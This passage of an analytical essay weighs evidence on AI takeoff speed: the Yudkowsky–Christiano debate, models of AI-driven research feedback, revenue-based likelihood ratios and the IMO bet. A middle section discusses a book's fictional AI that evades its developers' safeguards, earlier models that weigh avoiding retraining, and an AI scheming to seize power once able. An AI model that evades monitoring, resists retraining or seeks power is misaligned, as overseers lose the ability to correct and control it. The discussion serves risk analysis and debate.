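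Yudkowsky's objection is strong against people who choose what to measure after the event. It is weak against forecasts made beforehand, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss and METR's trend in time horizons. Choosing the measure in advance doesn't always favour skeptics of sudden jumps, though, since the models of 2026 ran well ahead of METR's trend. There is also still doubt about whether these measures are relevant. Nobody knows whether the time horizon behaves more like *k*, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear pile, which passes the critical threshold smoothly, or like the pile's radioactivity, whose growth changes abruptly there.

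Christiano in turn wanted people who say events have vindicated them to state beforehand what they expect. For example, he thought Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would quickly reach some value below $10 million a year and then double about once a year. Yudkowsky said he'd have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

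A forecast that loose is consistent with the claim that the early record is uninformative. But Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as events that had refuted Hanson and caught his readers unprepared. Surprises at this stage can count in favour of an abrupt takeoff only if their absence would count against it. He could avoid the conflict by saying that those systems refuted only some of Hanson's particular claims, such as the claim that AI would stay specialized, and are not evidence about a threshold. Christiano would accept a disagreement with no early tests, provided that neither side then took credit for its predictions.

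### Whether takeoff has begun

Christiano's test for slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. About eight years after his essay, a participant in a LessWrong discussion used this test against the gradualists. The participant argued that neither doubling had happened and that AI had had no discernible effect on output. By that standard takeoff had not begun, so no one could have observed that it was slow.

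One answer was that the old debate oversimplified takeoff by treating it as the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Programs that fall short of AGI can now do things most people once thought would require it, and they already make programmers and mathematicians more productive. On this view, takeoff has begun under conditions that nobody modeled.

The questioner replied that Christiano's claim had been about society. Christiano had predicted that very powerful AI would transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived, perhaps with annual growth reaching 50% some years before it reached 100%. The world plainly hasn't been transformed, so if takeoff has started, or if superintelligence is only a couple of years away, Christiano would call this a fast takeoff.

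One test counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and world output now grows at less than 3%. If the first one-year doubling started in January 2031, the four-year doubling would have to start by January 2027 for the takeoff to be slow. Each further year of ordinary growth delays the earliest possible slow takeoff by a year. A forecaster who expects ordinary growth until superintelligence remakes the economy in 2028 is therefore forecasting a fast takeoff, even if benchmark scores rise smoothly.

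Nobody has yet observed a slow takeoff. But the skeptics' claim is about jumps, and a takeoff can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff without a jump, for example if AI output grows smoothly tenfold a year. The record since 2019 is evidence about whether AI has jumped so far, but it provides almost no evidence about how fast the economy will grow later.

Ordinary economic growth also fits both views, because Yudkowsky expected it to last until the catastrophe and Christiano expected it to last until AI was much more powerful. Christiano suggested a bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He noted the drawback that Yudkowsky could not win until the catastrophe happened.

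### AI that does AI research

If the pattern of progress changes, the most likely cause is AI that speeds up its own development. In 2021 Christiano described a point at which people and AI together would make AI progress twice as fast as before, with another doubling of speed perhaps six months later and another three months after that. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped design a chip, and so halved the time it took to write a paper, would count as reaching that point. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast, including all its real bottlenecks. If a human gatekeeper always set the pace, his prediction would be wrong.

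Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on two effects, which Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use compute, and L the amount of research labour. In a common economic model,

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is each researcher's productivity. λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β is higher when each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, its labour is proportional to A, and growth becomes proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

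| λ − β | First three doublings, in months | What the model predicts next |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 12, 14.8, 18.2 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | Infinite growth after about 7.7 years |
| 1 | 12, 6, 3 | Infinite growth after 2 years |

The last row is the limiting case of the model, in which no work is duplicated and ideas do not run out. It has the same halving pattern that Christiano sketched. Nobody takes the infinities literally. Ord reads them as a sign that something outside the model must become dominant before that date.

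Ord also argues that the model makes infinite growth look too easy because it leaves out the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. If each round takes three months and produces one doubling, a year gives a 16-fold gain. If the rounds take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on, infinitely many fit into half a year. Rounds can't keep getting shorter forever, because running experiments and training the next model take time, so Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when they stop shrinking. Takeoff could still be very fast.

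This version of the economic model, which Ord takes from work by Davidson and colleagues, assumes that only efficiency improves. AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

The measurements of 2026 suggest a feedback loop that amplifies human research but does not yet sustain itself. The pile formula can be applied to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If AI's help with research explained the entire speed-up and its effects had fully played out, 1 / (1 − *k*) would equal 1.9 and *k* would be about 0.47. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a *k* between 0.33 and 0.64. This is only an illustration, and if the rounds of feedback are slow, the measured speed-up would understate the true factor. But a *k* of about one half means that progress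 would die away if people stopped contributing.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. Its agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, yet its best models' index scores rose only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's trend. Bottlenecks probably explain much of the gap. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, the other 54% would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. Some of the remaining work, such as deciding what to test, takes judgment, which models are still weaker at.

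None of this shows that the loop will stay below the threshold. If *k* went from near zero to about one half in a year or two, it could pass 1 soon. The speed-up is the quantity to watch, because it should grow steeply as *k* approaches 1.

Skeptics such as Pope can accept all of this, because they regard the loop as a different mechanism from a sharp jump. Automated researchers would move the field along its scaling curves faster and find better curves sooner, but no single step would have to be large. The loop also wouldn't release a huge store of wasted learning, as Pope thinks culture did for humans. It would speed up as AI did a larger share of the work. MacAskill, a philosopher who also doubts sharp leaps, guesses that in the year after AI fully automates its own development, the field will make as much progress as it would in three to five years at current rates. He puts the chance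 of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10 to 20%.

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected an AI's growth to break from its trend when the AI became able to do AI theory. That depends on whether AI gains this ability all at once or in parts. So far it has gained the ability in parts, starting with code and short experiments.

The distinction between fast, smooth progress and a sudden jump may not matter much to people outside the companies. Ord warns that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could produce larger jumps between released models and remove the chance to learn from AI of intermediate power. If a company's research ran at five times the old speed and it released a model every six months, each release would contain two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

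### Whether the 2025 book needs a discontinuity

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Critics asked whether that conclusion depends on a break between current systems and future ones. If it does, smooth progress counts against the book's argument as well as against fast takeoff.

Clara Collier argued that progress so far does tell us something about later stages in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Collier, their claim that humanity gets only one shot assumes that we can learn nothing about superintelligence from today's AI. She pointed out that AI had followed fairly predictable scaling laws, and that it had spent a good deal of time between the abilities of a village idiot and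 those of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky had once expected it to cross almost at once. She also saw a tension in their position, because the best evidence that extraordinarily advanced AI is coming is that current AI keeps getting better, yet in her reading they treat current AI as uninformative about what is coming.

Other reviewers raised the same difficulty, and the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several of their reviews. In one, MacAskill wrote that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely". He faulted the book for skipping the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use slightly subhuman AI to help align human-level AI, then use both to align something a little stronger, and so on. He borrowed a distinction from Christiano, who agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try but thinks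 people can learn from experiments and failures before it.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He shares Yudkowsky's view that an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but he thinks the argument works without one. He notes that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself very much until after it defeats humanity. He also objects that Collier treats continuous progress as if it were slow. *AI 2027* extrapolates existing trends and still ends in an intelligence explosion.

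Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers would have a great deal of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but a miss would still kill everyone. Failures with weaker AI are practice on an easier problem, and a weak AI that tries to seize power and fails gives nobody experience with one that can succeed. A weak AI might also never scheme, because it would gain nothing by scheming. In that case, the first AI able to seize power could be the first that seriously tries.

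Collier conceded in the comments that she had been careless in tying the book to an intelligence explosion, but she maintained that its scenario needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight, discovers that it can make itself more skilled during the run, and develops a way of thinking that gets past its developers' safeguards. A defender answered that earlier models in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable's abilities came from a few technical advances about as large as those separating GPT-4 from GPT-5.

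Another commenter gave a better version of the argument. Sable's new way of thinking happens to make it more capable, but an update that scrambled its reasoning without improving it could have defeated the monitoring nearly as easily. Safeguards can therefore fail abruptly while ability rises smoothly, and a chart of ability would show nothing unusual.

By this stage both sides accepted that progress might be gradual, that research on current models has some value, and that a misaligned AI able to take over the world must never be allowed to run. They disagreed about whether, and how reliably, lessons from AI that can't take over will apply to the first AI that can. Harms thought these lessons would help but would probably not be enough. Collier thought there was a strong case that they might be enough, and that this was sufficient to refute a book that claims death is nearly certain.

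She added that passing some level of intelligence would not by itself let an AI take over the world. That also depends on how people and other AI systems respond, and on slow physical work such as the repeated experiments that biologists told her any engineered organism would need. In her view, there is a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't take over, and people would gain real experience in that range.

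MacAskill's exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI arrived at the same issue. Bensinger objected that the book describes present research as insufficient, which is different from irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this left open the important question of how anyone could be so confident that all the work would fall short, including work done with the help of near-human AI and in the time gained by controlling it.

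Smooth progress in capabilities so far only partly supports Collier and MacAskill. It makes it more likely that there will be many intermediate systems to study, though a fast enough takeoff would leave little time to study them. It doesn't show that an AI will behave the same way once it can take over, because that depends on its motives and incentives. Checking whether safety findings from one generation of models hold in the next would give better evidence. But even that wouldn't cover the case Harms worries about, since every model tested so far has lacked the power to take over.

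## How large the update should be

Few people in this dispute have estimated how far the record of deep learning should move anyone, and their estimates are modest. In 2023 Christiano counted AI's commercial growth as a factor of 1.5 in favour of a slow takeoff. His method gives about 3.2 with revenue figures from late 2026. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that the heavy investment in AI counted as a factor of about 2. These are likelihood ratios by which to divide the prior odds of an abrupt takeoff, so the result also depends on the prior odds a person chooses.

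### Christiano's revenue calculation

Both sides expect AI to eventually make economic growth explosive, so Christiano asked how much AI would earn per year before that happened. On the slow view, general AI systems first earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the automation of the whole economy then continues a visible trend. On the fast view they earn less, but its proponents had not said how much less. Christiano supplied a range for them, from $10 million a year, which a few people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view.

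That range covers six tenfold steps, and he gave each step an equal chance of containing the takeoff. If AI revenue has reached R dollars a year and no takeoff has come, the share of the range already used up is:

s = (log₁₀ R − 7) / 6

If the fast-takeoff view is right, there was some probability s that a fast takeoff would have happened by now, so the probability of getting this far without one was 1 − s. If the slow-takeoff view is right, getting this far without one was nearly certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is therefore about 1 / (1 − s).

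Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn around $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six steps, so s is 1/3 and the ratio is 3/2.

Two companies now earn far more. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), a regulatory filing gives Anthropic a run rate of about $81 billion, the yearly revenue it would earn if its recent sales continued for twelve months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion. Together, the two figures total about $131 billion, which uses up about 69% of the range and gives a ratio of about 3.2.

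| Yearly AI revenue | Ratio if the range ends at $10 trillion | Ratio if it ends at $100 trillion | Credence in fast takeoff, from 50% (first ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 25% |
| $131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 24% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 14% |
| $10 trillion | no limit | 7 | 0% |

The third column extends the range to $100 trillion because Christiano was willing to do so, to be generous to the other side. Someone who already divided their odds by 1.5 in 2023 should now divide them by only a further 2.1, because the factor of 3.2 covers everything from $10 million up.

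The revenue figures are weak evidence. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's annualized figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) relies on one unnamed person for OpenAI's quarterly revenue and notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The sum also leaves out other AI developers.

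But errors of this size hardly matter on a log scale. If the true total were half of $131 billion, the ratio would be 2.7, and if it were double, 3.8. Multiplying actual third-quarter revenue ($10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic) by four gives a ratio of about 3. Christiano also suggested that AI companies' costs might be a more reliable measure than their revenue. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing. That averages more than $100 billion a year for one company, which gives a similar ratio.

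The choice of hypotheses affects the size of the update more than the dollar figures do. As a participant in the 2023 discussion restated the argument, Yudkowsky had thought AGI might have arrived by now and Christiano had not, so its absence favours Christiano, but it equally favours people who think AGI is impossible. Christiano accepted roughly this, if "now" means a level of AI revenue instead of a date. The ratio therefore compares only two views, and a forecaster who takes seriously a third, in which AI levels off, should raise the probability of that view too.

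Christiano also conceded that, until takeoff happens, evidence of this kind can only count against fast takeoff. He compared this to a disagreement between two people, one who thinks the world will end on a fixed date and one who thinks it will end at a random moment before then. Each day the world doesn't end makes the second person's view a little less likely.

### Whether believers in fast takeoff must predict revenue

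Byrnes objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he hadn't made. Byrnes thinks language models are not early versions of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about their revenue. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He argued that we shouldn't treat the law as spreading probability evenly from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then lose confidence in it when someone measures the half-life. To forecast chatbot revenue, Byrnes would look at what chatbots do and how large their markets are.

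Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about everything before takeoff. If language models transform the world before AGI in Byrnes's sense arrives, the takeoff was slow, and that kind of AGI is no longer what people should be preparing for. So Byrnes has to expect that language models won't transform the world first.

Byrnes suggested that they might level off after becoming about as important as the internet or the car. Christiano called that a fine view but asked where the ceiling was likely to be. If Byrnes thought the improbable part was going from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, his whole update might come in that range. Christiano then wanted to know what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out one of $10 trillion.

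Byrnes then argued that the early part of the range had never been in doubt. Translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so he thought it would have been very unreasonable to expect AI short of AGI to stay below $1 billion forever. He said Christiano's theory had made an obvious prediction and a startling one, and should get credit only for the second. He admitted he was guessing at what people had found obvious in the past. Christiano had not found it obvious that a program trained to imitate human text would handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers.

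This disagreement affects where the range in the formula starts. If it starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, 2023 revenue was no evidence and today's revenue gives a ratio of 2.1. If it starts at $100 billion, today's ratio is 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Whether the right ratio is above 3 or close to 1 therefore depends on what fast-takeoff proponents would have predicted for the earnings of AI that falls short of AGI, and few of them wrote down a prediction.

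Another participant defended Yudkowsky along similar lines, saying that some people distinguish a weak kind of thinking that doesn't scale into general ability from a strong kind that does. They look for signs of the strong kind in a model's output, and no amount of revenue from the weak kind will surprise them much. Christiano replied that he had seen only vague descriptions of this distinction and wanted a list of the tasks that language models can't do. He thought that people who believe in the distinction had generally been surprised by what the models achieved.

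Christiano also made a larger claim from the same evidence. He thought that rapid growth in revenue and investment, and signs that deep learning can automate real mental work, were nearly certain to appear if deep learning is going to transform the world and had perhaps a 25% chance of appearing otherwise, a likelihood ratio of about 4. His credence that scaling deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds. This update bears on whether takeoff will be abrupt only because it bears on whether language models are a dead end, as Byrnes believes.

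Christiano saw one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting much about existing systems: expecting AGI so soon that nothing else has time to grow. That position is easier to hold in 2026 than it was in 2023. OpenAI's quarterly revenue has nearly tripled in a year. If the $131 billion also tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion in about four. So a forecaster who expects explosive growth within two years expects it well inside the range Christiano assigned to the fast view. But revenue growth may slow. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to around 47%, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) points to a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

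### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's factor of 2 is an update against Byrnes's scenario, in which a simple new algorithm causes a sudden leap. He reasoned that people who expect that scenario predict almost nothing about investment in earlier AI, while gradualists predict a great deal of it, and a great deal has happened. He added that the update makes little difference to anyone who was very confident beforehand. He disagreed with some safety researchers, who believe the evidence has already falsified the scenario.

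He also gave probabilities for several kinds of abrupt progress, and they are easy to confuse.

| Event | Greenblatt's probability (2025) |
|---|---|
| A small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | about 3% |
| A jump worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| A jump of that size at any point before extreme superintelligence | about 20% |

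For the first event to happen, a team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of AI companies, must start from something unimpressive and build powerful AI within two weeks, before any better-equipped group does. Greenblatt also assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back. Byrnes's estimate of the interval ran from almost nothing to two years, so the 3% covers only the most extreme cases he considers possible, and is not Greenblatt's probability that Byrnes is right about the missing algorithm. Greenblatt called 3% roughly his own view, and said he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who find the event more likely.

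Almost none of those conditions apply to the second event. Any developer could cause it, with any amount of compute, and the result need not be superintelligence. The jump only has to equal two years of progress, which he equates with perhaps 400 times more effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms).

The third event covers the second plus the period after AI has automated AI research. If no jump has happened before that period, his figures imply about an 11% chance of one during it (10 points out of the remaining 90). He thinks more compute, more research and AI's own contribution to research all make large discoveries more likely. He also thinks people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate jumps of this kind.

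Greenblatt described another route to a very fast takeoff, without giving it a number. He estimates that ten times more effective compute currently moves an AI up the range of human performance by about one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average person to someone who outperforms five people in six. Near AGI, the same increase might move it four to six standard deviations. AI would then cross most of the human range in months, or perhaps weeks, even if its developers only continued to scale.

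His doubts about a sudden leap don't depend on language models leading to superintelligence, because he would expect a different method to arrive fairly gradually as well. He put about 65% on language models being the main route to full automation of AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035, and perhaps 30% on developers reaching superintelligence essentially by scaling them.

Christiano's best-known probability is for yet another event. In early 2022 he gave "hard takeoff" about 30%, and he usually judges takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar estimate from forecasters on the site Metaculus, who put 69% on his version of a slow takeoff, about four points lower than before his debate with Yudkowsky. A takeoff can fail the output test without any small team or any jump, so the tenfold gap between Greenblatt's 3%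 and Christiano's 30% doesn't measure how much they disagree.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad is the only case in which Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave probabilities in advance and the outcome is now known. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks the sixth.

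Christiano then wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a factor of two, because Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, a factor of 1.1, since both men had thought failure likely (92% against 84%). Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his own credence in hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. His credence would rise less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

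That is roughly what happened in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* describes OpenAI's claim to the same level for an experimental model working under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Both systems solved only the first five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter under the bet reports that the prediction market on it resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

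So the outcome moves the odds toward Yudkowsky. Christiano said in advance that he would move from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The update should be smaller because the sixth problem went unsolved. A factor of 1.5, for instance, would take him from 30% to 39%.

The evidence is weak, for reasons Christiano gave before he knew the result. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field and it had little economic importance, so his general case for smooth progress in crowded, valuable areas did not apply. Others pointed out that neither he nor Yudkowsky had spent more than a few hours on the question. One thought a win for Yudkowsky should shift an observer's relative trust in the two men by a factor of about 1.05, not 2. Christiano conceded it would be reasonable not to update very much.

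The result was not a jump either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Before the contest, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and in 2024 Google's specialized AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40. Because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, it could show only that AI had become more reliable on problems already within reach and had not made extremely rapid progress.

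An event can therefore happen sooner than forecast without breaking a trend. Christiano's 8% in 2022 was too low, but by the spring of 2025 someone following the models closely would have found the medal unremarkable. The surprise is stronger evidence that AI will arrive early than that it will arrive abruptly, which fits Christiano's advance statement that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

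### Multiplying arguments that overlap

The investment factor of 2 mostly repeats evidence already counted in the revenue factor of 3.2. Companies attract investment largely because their revenue is growing and their models keep improving, so multiplying the two factors to get 6.4 would overstate the update.

Each new likelihood ratio has to take the earlier evidence as known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smooth benchmark scores have a 90% chance if no jump is coming and a 30% chance if one is, a ratio of 3 against a jump. Steady revenue growth has an 80% chance without a jump and 40% with one, a ratio of 2. If the two were independent, the combined ratio would be 6. But smooth scores make steady revenue growth more likely whether or not a jump is coming. Given smooth scores, revenue growth might have an 85% chance without a jump and 75% with one. The combined ratio is then (0.90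 × 0.85) / (0.30 × 0.75), or 3.4. A forecaster who began with a 50% chance of a jump should end at about 23%, whereas multiplying the original ratios would have given 14%.

The skeptics' first two premises overlap in the same way. If many modest refinements drive progress, we should expect smooth curves, so someone who has already updated on the curves should update little further on the absence of a decisive insight.

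Overlap also limits how much smooth progress can count against a jump. For the forecaster in the first section, who split the jump hypothesis equally between constant lurches and a late threshold, one smooth decade gave a ratio of 1.5 against a jump. A second smooth decade raises the ratio to 1.8 rather than 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), because by then most of the remaining credence in a jump belongs to the threshold version, which smooth decades don't count against. However many smooth decades follow, the ratio never passes 2, so the forecaster's credence in a jump falls from 50% toward 33% but no lower. Lowering it further would take evidence about the threshold itself, such as AI passing the point where the threshold was expected and continuing as before.

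The Olympiad factor also can't be combined directly with the others, because it compares two people's forecasts, while the revenue factor compares two theories of takeoff. Dividing 3.2 by 2 to get a net factor of 1.6 toward slow takeoff assumes that trust in Yudkowsky as a forecaster translates fully into belief in fast takeoff.

### Answering an argument for jumps

The other common mistake is to treat the failure of an argument for jumps as an argument against them. People are most likely to make it with the third premise, about evolution. Tom Davidson, who built Open Philanthropy's model of takeoff, made a rare attempt to put a number on the evolution argument, reported in Scott Alexander's account of the model on Astral Codex Ten. Davidson considered a strengthened version in which evolution selects for speed, produces cheetahs and falcons, and then accidentally produces humans, who build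 cars and rockets. He thought he would be two to three times as likely to see this in a world where some new technique can make AI improve far faster within months. He kept the factor small because the case is hypothetical, it is only one case, and evolution differs from AI research.

Suppose someone gives such a technique a 20% chance before thinking about evolution, and considering evolution multiplies the odds by 2.5, which raises the chance to 38%. If Pope's essay convinces them completely, they should go back to 20%. If they also counted the essay as evidence against jumps and divided the odds by 2.5 again, they would wrongly end up at 9%.

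The same calculation applies if this person is only partly convinced. Suppose they are 80% sure that Pope is right and that the human leap had a 95% chance even without any general tendency to leap. They put the other 20% on their earlier view, with the 40% chance implied by their factor of 2.5. The overall chance is then 84%, the factor falls to about 1.2, and their credence ends at 23%, slightly above where it started.

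Some replies both remove a reason to expect jumps and give a reason to doubt them, and the two are easy to confuse. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. That removes a reason to expect jumps. He then argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, so they will not leave such changes unused. This is a separate claim, and it counts against jumps if it is true. Alexander's illustration in "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano" is a company that makes ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap overnight, which can happen only because nobody had been trying to sell anything. The tenfold increase in reasoning compute between o1 and o3 suggests that AI companies sometimes leave a productive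 method underfunded for a while, so the second claim needs evidence of its own.

If sudden jumps were likely, somebody would probably have found a good reason to expect them, so each time the best available reason fails, jumps become slightly less plausible. The effect is small while other arguments, such as Byrnes's about a missing algorithm, remain open.

The other side can just as easily make the same mistake. If Byrnes is right that revenue is not evidence about takeoff, a forecaster who had moved from 50% to 24% because of revenue should return to 50%, but Byrnes's objection doesn't justify going to 60%.

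### What the starting point decides

The same evidence leaves people with different starting points far apart.

| Credence in an abrupt takeoff beforehand | After a ratio of 2 | After 3.2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 69% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

A likelihood ratio of 4 against sudden jumps lowers a person's probability of a jump from 50% to 20%, which many would call a change of mind. The same ratio lowers 99% to only 96%. Both people have updated correctly, yet they remain 76 points apart. The confident person's estimated chance of being wrong has quadrupled, from 1% to about 4%, but a listener would be unlikely to notice.

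The best defence of Yudkowsky in the 2023 discussion was a reply to Christiano's complaint that fast-takeoff proponents were not acknowledging the evidence against them. One participant answered that Yudkowsky could accept a factor of 4 update against fast takeoff and still hold it as his leading hypothesis, so his behaviour would look the same from outside. Critics could fault him for starting out too confident, a charge the participant had some sympathy with, but not for failing to update.

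Christiano replied that evidence on a messy subject normally favors one realistic view over another by a factor of about two at most. Ten such updates take a person from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. He also distrusted any forecasting method that assigns 99.9% to a claim and doesn't change it until overwhelming evidence arrives.

The starting point therefore needs its own support, and the available base rates are low. Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress in algorithms for standard computing problems, measured on a log scale, came from big jumps. In Grace's survey, the share from large breaks was 14%. Both figures measure the share of progress that came in jumps, not the probability of a jump in AI. A field can make 90% of its progress smoothly and still have one jump that matters more than everything else. A critic of Christiano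 made this point about new technologies in general, arguing that a few have such large effects that a low base rate is little comfort to anyone who had invested in the old ones.

Base rates of that size would support a starting credence near the top of the table. Anyone who starts at 99% is relying on a specific argument, such as the claim that intelligence has a simple core or the human precedent. They would need a total factor of 99 to reach even odds, which would take about twenty years at a factor of two every three years.
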